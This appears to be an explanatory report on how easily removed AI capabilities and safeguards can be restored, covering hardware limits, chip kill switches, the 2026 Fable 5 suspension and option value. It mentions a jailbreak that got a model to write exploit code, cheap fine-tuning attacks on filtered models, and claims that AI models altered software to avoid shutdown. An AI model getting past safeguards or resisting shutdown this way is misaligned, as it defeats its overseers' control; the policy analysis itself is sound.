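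Cliff and colleagues describe five levels of nuclear disarmament. At the first, a state dismantles its warheads and stops producing material for new ones. At the second, it also destroys the warheads' cores, called pits. At the third, it destroys its remaining stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium and lets inspectors monitor its nuclear facilities. At the fourth, it gives up the plants that could produce more of either material. At the fifth, it gives up every nuclear facility, including power reactors.

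Some steps that states take fall well short of these levels. A state that has only removed the warheads from its missiles and stored them could put the warheads back within hours or days. Technicians disabled facilities at Yongbyon in North Korea in a way that would delay a restart by only about a year.

The table applies the three measures of time, cost and visibility to these cases and the earlier ones.

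| Reversal or conversion | Time | Main cost | What others could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the mining limit with Nvidia's leaked driver | 18 days until the leak, then one installation | A download | Copies of the driver online, but not who installs it |
| Lifting the limit on the later cards with NiceHash's program | About a year until full speed, then one installation | Programmers' work, done once | The published program |
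| Switching a remotely controlled weapon to autonomous attack | One upload, if the software is ready | Earlier development and testing | Large tests, and perhaps the attacks themselves |
| Rebuilding a crewed helicopter without a cockpit | 10 months to a prototype that had not flown | Engineering, and new parts for every aircraft | The shape of the aircraft |
| Returning stored warheads to missiles | Hours to days | Transport and handling | Movements at military bases |
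| Restarting the disabled facilities at Yongbyon | About a year, by design | Repairs | Work at a known site |

A physical change can be quicker to reverse than a software limit, because the time depends largely on how much of what the person needs is missing. A state can return warheads to their missiles within days because all the parts still exist. Outsiders took about a year to completely lift the software limit on Nvidia's later cards because they lacked Nvidia's own code, although the cards had all their parts. Hardware differs from software more consistently in the other two measures, since each machine needs its own parts and other people can often see the work.

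Cliff and colleagues explain that recovery depends on which part is missing. Closing a plant that produces weapons material hardly delays rearmament if the state has kept a large stock of that material. Similarly, deleting training data hardly delays recovery for a company that has kept a checkpoint of the trained model. They note that disabling a facility can have as much effect as demolishing it, if the damage is so great that building a new one would be cheaper than repairing it. Further damage doesn't raise the cost of recovery, just as better unlearning doesn't raise it once training a new model is cheaper than restoring the old one.

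A good removal is quick to carry out and slow to undo. Cliff and colleagues describe a proposal by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy researcher, to fill the hollow pits of warheads with tangled steel wire so that they could no longer explode. In principle, a state could disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks. To use one again, it would have to take the warhead apart, cut open the pit and remake it. Current methods for language models fall far short of that standard. Unlearning is also quick to apply, but it is usually about as quick to reverse, and even filtering pretraining data only briefly delays someone who has suitable texts.

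The skills needed to rebuild a warhead may also fade with time, whereas model weights don't, although using them still requires software that can run them. Machinists learn to make warhead parts on the job, and Cliff and colleagues cite an argument that these skills could fade within a generation if nobody trained successors. A state would then have to rediscover them, but New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* argues that it would not be in the same position as the first bomb builders, because everyone now knows that such weapons are possible.

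Several weak measures can add up to a strong one if each is visible. Muti and colleagues point out that a state which has to reverse many steps is more likely to be detected early, even if each step is fairly easy. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of noticing any one step, independently of the others. Their chance of noticing at least one of three steps is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ ≈ 0.66

A person who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a private computer may have almost no chance of being noticed at any step, so additional safeguards in the weights would add work but almost no risk of discovery. A company that hosts the model is better able to detect such attempts because every fine-tuning job and request passes through its servers.

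### Limits built into AI chips

A limit built into a chip might be harder to remove than one in a model's weights. Malek (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch*, an undergraduate thesis at Princeton University, argues that software controls are inadequate because AI models have already broken rules in their system prompts and altered software to avoid being shut down. Malek simulated a graphics chip to find which resources to remove to slow it most effectively, and chose shared memory, a small, fast store divided into banks. Malek then designed a circuit that can switch off some of these banks while the chip is running.

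An AI model could not switch the banks back on by rewriting its own weights or prompt. But if firmware controls when the circuit acts, anyone who can install different firmware could reverse the instruction. Chip makers can restrict this by making the chip reject any update without a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Lifting the limit would then be much harder for an outsider, but still easy for the manufacturer, a thief with the key, or a government that could compel the manufacturer to use it. The limit would also be only as reliable as the manufacturer's procedures, as Nvidia found when it published a driver meant for internal use.

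A manufacturer could block that route by making the chip impossible to update, but then it couldn't correct mistakes in the limit. Nvidia, for example, used a driver update to restore the mining limit after an earlier driver had removed it. A compromise is to allow updates but permanently mark the chip so that it refuses older firmware. If Nvidia's cards had refused older drivers, miners could not have gone back to the one without the limit. They could still have declined the new driver, unless the card needed it to keep working. Refusing older drivers also would not have stopped Nvidia from lifting the limit itself in October 2022.

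The limit must also apply to the right work. Nvidia's driver checked for the characteristics of one mining algorithm, a fairly narrow target. According to Wuebbling's announcement, people also use the same chips for weather simulation, gene sequencing and deep learning. A limit on shared memory would slow every program that relies on that memory, so a manufacturer would have to accept that loss or find a way to recognise the AI work it wanted to stop. Trying to recognise AI work would give users a reason to disguise their programs. A limit in new chips also wouldn't affect the chips people already own.

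Even a chip limit that nobody could lift would do little to stop people from restoring capabilities, because fine-tuning uses so little computation. If every available chip ran at half speed, the attack on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would take 34 hours instead of 17 and cost about $200 instead of $100. Pretraining the same model would take an extra 61,000 chip-hours and cost about $180,000 more, and for a leading model the extra cost could be hundreds of millions of dollars. The limit would therefore hinder someone building a new model much more than someone who already has the weights and wants to restore removed capabilities.

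## How does restoring software compare with reversing an institutional decision?

A government can take a capability away from the public by ordering the company that hosts a model to stop offering it, even though the hardware and the model's weights stay the same. In June 2026 the US government did this to two of Anthropic's models, then reversed its decision within three weeks. Enough of the dates are public to estimate how much of the delay in restoring access came from the decision and how much from the software.

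### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including filters called classifiers. When a classifier blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

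Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order from the Commerce Department, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

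The order stretched export law by treating access to a model on Anthropic's own servers as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce did not treat remote use of software as an export. Commerce also chose a fast procedure, a private "is-informed" letter to a single company. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told Congress that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

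The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Administration officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full cyber abilities and that Anthropic had not taken their request to fix it seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

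Anthropic later tested less capable models on the same flaws. Several could find them, and every model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those tests are right, the suspension did little to stop an attacker from repeating what the Amazon researchers had done. It may still have protected against a worse jailbreak that nobody had found yet.

### What the decision took and what the software took

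The first talks, on 15 June, ended without agreement, as The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, and its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the next day Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide.

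The reversal took government testing and new promises as well as negotiation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a common industry standard. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. When the government cleared Mythos 5 for the approved organisations, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

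On the software side, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company mentions no change to the model's weights. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

Since Anthropic built the classifier while the talks were going on, the total delay was roughly

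delay = the longer of (time to reach agreement, time to build the classifier) + time to reopen access

The first part took 18 days and the second took one day. Anthropic doesn't say how long the classifier alone took, so it could have taken up to the full 18 days. Later work to make the company's biology classifier more precise took several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That work involved rewriting the rules, consulting experts, and retraining and testing the classifier.

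Anthropic designed Mythos 5 to do cybersecurity work that Fable 5 blocks, so its return probably didn't depend on the new Fable classifier. It was still unavailable for 14 days. This is rough evidence that most of the delay came from reaching a decision rather than restoring software, although government testing may have taken up part of that time.

The account of the safeguards comes mainly from Anthropic, which had good reason to present them well. The 99% figure covers one known technique and does not measure how the classifier would perform against a new one. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that is the company's summary of their view. If the summary is accurate, the testers thought highly of the old safeguards too, which raises further doubt about how much the new classifier contributed to the reversal.

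### What had not come back

Fable 5 returned with tighter limits. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions blocked. The coding complaint fits Anthropic's description of the new classifier, but the biology blocks may not be new, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions from launch day.

Anthropic relaxed some of the limits in September, when it released a successor, Fable 5.1, and allowed people to use it to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic estimates that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Within about two months of the settlement, the company had permitted much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a jailbreak to do, and it could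 do this by adjusting the safeguards around the model.

Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to an earlier version in early June, and that Anthropic had just offered access to the European Union, which lost it days later. The approved list of 26 June contained more than 100 companies and federal agencies, all from the United States. In September Anthropic was still offering the successor, Mythos 5.1, only to US organisations, and said it was working with the government to include international partners. The legal ban had ended after 18 days, but its practical effect on foreign partners lasted more than two months.

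Another suspension also remained possible. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). A customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal authority. On 30 June, the day Commerce withdrew the controls, Mayer Brown's lawyers described the case as pending. In July Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

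Social scientists call it path dependence when earlier choices make later ones easier or harder. After a decision, people sign contracts, buy equipment, train staff and form expectations, and reversing the decision doesn't undo these changes. Suppose a foreign bank lost access to a model in June and signed a one-year contract with another supplier in July. If the original supplier restores access in September, it has easily reversed its own decision, but the bank has a reason to stay with the new supplier until the following July. The longer a decision stands, the more of these adjustments build up. Such adjustments can also preserve a safeguard, since a company that hired a testing team to comply with a rule may keep the team after the rule ends.

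### A dropped pledge

Institutions remove safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. Anthropic pledged to pause if a model's capabilities exceeded what its protections were designed for. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge.

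The company's main reason was competition. An executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

The pledge had always been easier to remove than many people believed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had pushed for the change points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The writer accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

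Anthropic could easily put the pledge to pause back into its Responsible Scaling Policy, since it published versions 3.1 through 3.4 within 134 days of version 3.0. Restoring the pledge's credibility would be harder. A promise to pause matters only if people expect the company to keep it when pausing is expensive, and they have now seen Anthropic withdraw one before keeping it became expensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and objects that Anthropic now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

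A new pledge would probably need something the old one lacked, such as an outside body with the power to enforce it or matching promises from competitors. Matching promises would also address the objection that led Anthropic to drop the old pledge. Anthropic can't arrange either of these alone, so restoring the pledge is much harder than removing it, even though both involve editing the same document.

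### A revoked executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. Among other things, it required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed another order, which required agencies to review what they had done under the old one and to suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy.

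A later president could sign the revoked order again in a day. That would restore the legal duty to report, but not the work agencies had done before the revocation. They would have to assign staff, write detailed instructions and set up a way to receive the reports. Companies that had stopped preparing reports would have to start again.

Some of that work survived. The Commerce Department had set up the AI Safety Institute to carry out its part of the order, and the institute tested models for dangerous capabilities. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. A year later, CAISI was able to test Fable 5's safeguards within days of the suspension, which would have been much harder if the government had dismissed its staff. An organisation that outlasts the order behind it is like a saved checkpoint, because nobody has to build it again from the beginning.

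The government has since restored a weaker version of the safeguard. On 2 June 2026, about 16 months after the revocation, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Chatham House reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days and that the government shortened it after lobbying. Officials may learn more about some models than they did from the old reports, since they can now test the models themselves. But a developer can decline to take part, though it then risks receiving a letter like the one Anthropic received.

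### Policies, orders and statutes

The formal steps for removing an institutional safeguard are usually close to those for restoring it.

| Form of safeguard | Who has to agree to remove it | What restoring it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary company policy | The company's leaders | A new version, and outsiders' trust that the company will keep to it |
| Letter under an existing export law | The Commerce Secretary | Another letter |
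| Executive order | The president | A new signature, and time for agencies to rebuild their rules and teams |
| Federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president, or two thirds of both houses without the president | The same votes again, and then the agencies' work |

A statute is the hardest of these to remove and, once Congress has repealed it, the hardest to restore. Supporters would again need a majority in each house, perhaps after elections had changed the membership. A company can restore a voluntary policy in an afternoon, but it can also drop the policy just as quickly.

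Companies' voluntary policies have sometimes led to laws. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's policy with helping persuade OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, and says California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act then made the idea of such a framework part of the law. Anthropic couldn't repeal either statute, but the laws cover the framework only in general, so they did not prevent the company from dropping the pause from its own policy.

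Officials can also weaken a rule without repealing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended export controls to model weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. An unenforced rule gives no protection, but while it stays on the books, officials can in principle restore it by announcing that they will enforce it again, which takes less work than writing a new one.

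A statute can also make decisions faster. Lutnick could act against Anthropic in a day because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 had given his department broad powers. Whether those powers cover remote access is doubtful. Congress was considering a bill to grant this authority, the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it. The department could send another such letter on its own, but Congress would have to pass a law to prevent it.

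### When institutions are faster

Institutions can sometimes act faster than software can be restored. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and Trump revoked Biden's order with a signature. Outsiders took about a year to completely lift the limit on Nvidia's later graphics cards, and OpenAI took 25 days to correct a setting in its own product. Restoring software can be very fast when someone already has the right file or data. For example, one person can remove a model's refusals in minutes. A single official with the necessary authority can act about as fast.

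The difference in speed depends partly on how many people have to agree, and probably also on what they have to be convinced of. Lutnick needed only a plausible worry to suspend Fable 5. To lift the suspension, he needed some assurance that the worry no longer applied, which took tests, meetings and promises. The same official, using the same kind of letter, therefore took hours to impose the controls and 18 days to withdraw them. One case can't establish a rule, but officials who are blamed more for a disaster than for a delay would tend to behave this way.

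Critics objected to the suspension's speed as much as its substance. Chatham House argued that the repeated changes confused markets and cut off allies and foreign safety institutes, whose cooperation the United States would need in a crisis. Members of Congress from both parties asked whether the export control bureau should write general rules instead of reacting to single cases. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". With a slower procedure that included a review by other departments, officials might have learned that less capable models could do the same thing. But Fable 5 would have stayed available in the meantime, which would have been a serious mistake if their fears had been right.

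### Skills that people lose

An organisation that withdraws an AI tool usually returns the work to people who did it before. Their skill is a safeguard if the tool fails, but it can decline while they rely on the tool.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for such a decline at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used it. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

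Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The difference of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which makes the result more surprising.

The study does not prove that using AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign some doctors to work with AI and others to work without it for the whole period, so anything else that changed at the clinics could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the system arrived. Busier doctors may have had less time for each one. Three months is also a short time for a specialist to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations.

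The examinations with AI provide another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% from before the system arrived. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could have lowered both rates. Deskilling could have too, if the doctors had begun to search less carefully whether or not the system was on. A trial that kept some doctors away from the system throughout would be a much better test of deskilling.

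The study did not follow the doctors after the clinics took the system away, so it can't show whether their detection rate would recover within a week, after some retraining or not at all. If AI did cause the decline, regular practice without it may not prevent one, because these doctors still did 47% of their examinations unaided. A clinic can switch the system off immediately, but it would need to measure its doctors' unaided detection rate beforehand to know how well they would perform without it.

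## When is it better for a removal to be permanent?

A clinic whose doctors struggle without AI can easily switch the system back on. A developer that has removed dangerous knowledge from a model faces a harder decision about whether to keep a copy of the original. Keeping one lets the developer restore the knowledge later, but someone could also steal the copy or restore the knowledge for a bad reason. Permanent removal is better when the expected harm from those risks exceeds the expected benefit of having the knowledge back. The decision is much easier for a removed safeguard, because restoring refusals seldom does more harm than leaving some legitimate questions unanswered.

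### Reasons to delete every copy

The argument for permanence starts from the risk that a stored copy gets out. A thief could take it, or the company could publish it by mistake, as Nvidia did with the driver that lifted its mining limit. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, and neither does a stolen model that someone has posted online. Even a small risk adds up over time. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is

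1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

A stolen model adds to the danger only while it can do something that public models can't. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If open-weight developers leave the same knowledge in their models, deleting a copy may protect the public for only a year or two. If they filter that knowledge out too, the copy stays dangerous for longer.

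The argument also assumes that later managers may face pressure to restore what earlier ones removed, because they need revenue or a government demands access. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days when customers objected, and Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its pledge to pause. Neither company was restoring dangerous knowledge, but a company could face similar pressure to do so. Deleting the copy prevents later managers from giving in to that pressure, but it also prevents them from restoring the knowledge for good reasons, even though they will know more than today's managers do. This premise therefore supports deletion only if later decisions are likely to be worse than today's.

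The case for permanent removal also assumes that outsiders trust a limit only if its owner cannot easily lift it. Suppose two competing companies agree to remove cyberattack skills from their models. If either could restore the skills in an afternoon, the other would have a reason to keep a version with those skills ready. The agreement would be more credible if restoring them took a year and hundreds of millions of dollars.

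Deletion provides that assurance only if outsiders can verify it and the company has no other easy way to restore what it removed. If the company kept the texts its filter flagged, for example, the deletion would do little to reassure its competitor.

### Reasons to keep one

A removal may be a mistake or cover too much. Needs can also change faster than a company can train a new model. On 16 April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model for vetted customers only. On 29 May it opened the model to selected US government and allied partners and began sponsoring access for outside developers of biodefence tools, according to *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026). One user, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is using it in vaccine development, including work against a strain of Ebola that has no licensed vaccine. The World Health Organization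 had declared the outbreak of that strain an emergency only twelve days before OpenAI widened access.

A developer that had permanently removed virology knowledge from all its models could not have offered this help. Buntz describes plans and partners but reports no results, so it is too early to say how much the model contributes.

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that people who defend against biological threats need tools as powerful as the threats. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian account of a TIME article, reports that many chatbots refuse to say which mutations help the COVID virus spread, because attackers could use the same knowledge. James Diggans, a vice-president at the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience, called such restrictions frustrating but the right decision. So some people support restrictions that hinder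 their own work, at least when the alternative is to give everyone access.

### Option value

Economists measure the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that could be preserved or developed. An owner who preserves the land this year can still develop it next year, but one who develops it now can't undo the development. If the owner will learn more about the land's value in the meantime, preserving it has an extra benefit, now usually called option value.

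Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a version with two periods. Applied to a removed capability, it becomes

option value = E[max(*R*, *N*)] − max(E[*R*], E[*N*])

where *R* is the value of restoring the capability, *N* is the value of leaving it out, and E means the expected value. The first term is the average result if the developer learns the facts and then picks the better option. The second is the result if it has to pick now. Option value can't be negative, because a developer that learns nothing useful can still make the choice it would have made at the start. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

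Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable only if the decision-maker learns something from it and can still act on what it learns. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, likewise explains that delay has no benefit if the uncertainty can't be resolved. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whatever the decision-maker chose. That assumption fits an outbreak, which happens whether or not a developer has kept its model's knowledge of virology, better than it fits misuse, since a developer may only be able to learn how people misuse a capability by letting them use it.

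The land example also leaves out any permanent harm from waiting. The OECD chapter points out that in climate policy both acting and waiting have permanent effects, because a government can't recover money it spends on controls and can't undo warming if it delays. A developer with a copy of dangerous knowledge is in a similar position, because it can't reverse a deletion or a leak.

### An example with invented numbers

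Suppose a developer has removed virology knowledge from its public model and is deciding whether to keep the complete version for another year. There is a 20% chance of an outbreak, in which case restoring the knowledge for vetted laboratories would be worth $300 million. Whether or not there is an outbreak, restoring it would also create a 5% chance of misuse causing $2 billion of damage, an expected cost of $100 million. The expected net value of restoration is therefore $200 million in an outbreak and −$100 million otherwise.

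If the developer had to choose now, restoring the knowledge would be worth 0.2 × 200 − 0.8 × 100 = −$40 million on average, so the developer would leave it out and get zero. If the developer can wait, it will restore the knowledge only in an outbreak, which is worth 0.2 × 200 = $40 million on average. The option value is therefore $40 million, far more than the cost of storing a file.

So far the example assumes perfect security and perfect managers. Now add a 1% chance that someone steals the copy, with an expected damage of $1 billion, and a 25% chance that managers give in to pressure and restore the knowledge when there is no outbreak. The developer should keep the copy if

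*p* · (*B* − *M*) > (1 − *p*) · *w* · *M* + *s* · *L*

Here *p* is the chance of an outbreak, *B* the benefit of restoration during one, *M* the expected damage from misuse after restoration, *w* the chance of an unjustified restoration, *s* the chance of theft, and *L* the damage from theft. The left side is still $40 million. The right side is $20 million + $10 million = $30 million, so keeping the copy is still worth $10 million.

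The table changes only the chance of misuse after restoration. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Chance of misuse | Value of restoring in an outbreak | Cost of theft and unjustified restoration | Net value of keeping the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52 | 18 | 34 |
| 5% | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| 6.25% | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| 15% | 0 | 70 | −70 |

If the chance of misuse is above 6.25%, the developer should delete the copy. With perfect security and perfect managers, the copy would keep some value until that chance reached 15%, when restoring the knowledge would no longer be worthwhile even in an outbreak. Between 6.25% and 15%, a careful developer could still use the knowledge well, but it should delete the copy because it can't rely on its security or its later managers.

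The example also assumes that deletion is final. If the developer could train the knowledge back in for $50 million during an outbreak, the stored copy would save only that cost. Before counting the other risks, it would be worth 0.2 × 50 = $10 million, no more than the expected loss from theft. Cheap relearning therefore weakens the case for keeping a copy, though it also means that deletion gives less protection. If retraining were slow, the copy would be more valuable again, because the retrained knowledge might come too late to help in the outbreak.

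Real decisions probably depend more on the basic estimates than on option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered much less than what the forest was worth. A developer has only rough guesses about misuse. If misuse could cause $1 trillion of damage instead of $2 billion, a chance of misuse above 0.03% would be enough to rule out restoring the knowledge for a $300 million benefit. But an outbreak could also cause damage on that scale, and restoring the knowledge might then be worth far more.

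### Restoring knowledge only for trusted users

Some designs would let a developer give trusted users the benefit of the knowledge while offering the public a model without it. The simplest is to keep two versions from one training run, which selective gradient masking allows. Shilov and colleagues found that, at their usual settings, even the complete version knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. Looser settings raised that to 70%, but they also raised the restricted version's knowledge of biology from the equivalent of 1% of the computation to 12%. Filtering out the biology articles instead left the equivalent of 5%.

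This design depends on the complete version never leaking. Although jailbreaking the public version gains an attacker little, anyone who steals the complete version gets all the capabilities that were removed from the public one.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained a model of 800 million weights with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The host switches on only the modules each user is allowed to use. One training run produced five versions that closely matched separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training computation. When half the training data had no labels, the model without its modules performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model trained with 60% of the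 computation, while the filtered model performed like one trained with 85%.

The removed subjects were also about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as filtered ones, but the attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge. They have not tested whether later training as a chat assistant would weaken the separation.

Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could publish open-weight models without the sensitive modules. A developer that did so but kept the modules for trusted users would have to guard them from theft. Each module has 49 million weights, which take up only about 98 megabytes at two bytes per weight. If a thief published one, everyone who had downloaded the rest of the model could add that subject back.

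A developer can also add a restricted skill to a finished model. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) did this with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. They added private experts that run only if a separate service confirms that the user has permission, regardless of what the prompt contains. In 96 test events without valid permission, no private expert ran. When they switched off an ordinary LoRA add-on in a similar way, parts of it still ran 1,225 times.

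The guarantee covers an attacker who can write any prompt but can't change the weights, the software, the host computer or the service that checks permission. It applies only to the added experts, since the public part of the model may already have a similar skill. The added skill, using software tools, raised the success rate from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test but made almost no difference on another, so a developer has to check separately that the restricted part is useful.

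O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the filtered-out knowledge in a controlled database that a closed model can access, so that no weights store it. Anyone who stole the model would get only the filtered version, and a jailbreak without access to the database would expose less. O'Brien and colleagues consider this useful because filters on questions and answers are unlikely to stop every attack.

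The developer would have to protect the database instead, and people can read a database without any model. An attacker could also use it to fine-tune the knowledge into a filtered model, which requires a well-chosen collection of texts. If the texts are already public, a thief gains only the selection, but unpublished material would need as much protection as a complete model. The design also works only if the model can make good use of what it reads, and O'Brien and colleagues tested this only with fairly easy questions.

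All these designs depend on trusting the right people, and an attacker with a trusted user's password could get past any of them. Companies might not decide alone whom to trust. The US government, for example, had a list of organisations approved to use Mythos 5.

None of the designs stops the developer from giving everyone access, so they don't address the worries about later managers and competitors. A developer could partly address these by encrypting the complete version and dividing the key among five outside organisations, at least three of which would have to agree to unlock it. This works only if no unencrypted copy survives and the organisations can resist the same pressure the developer would face.
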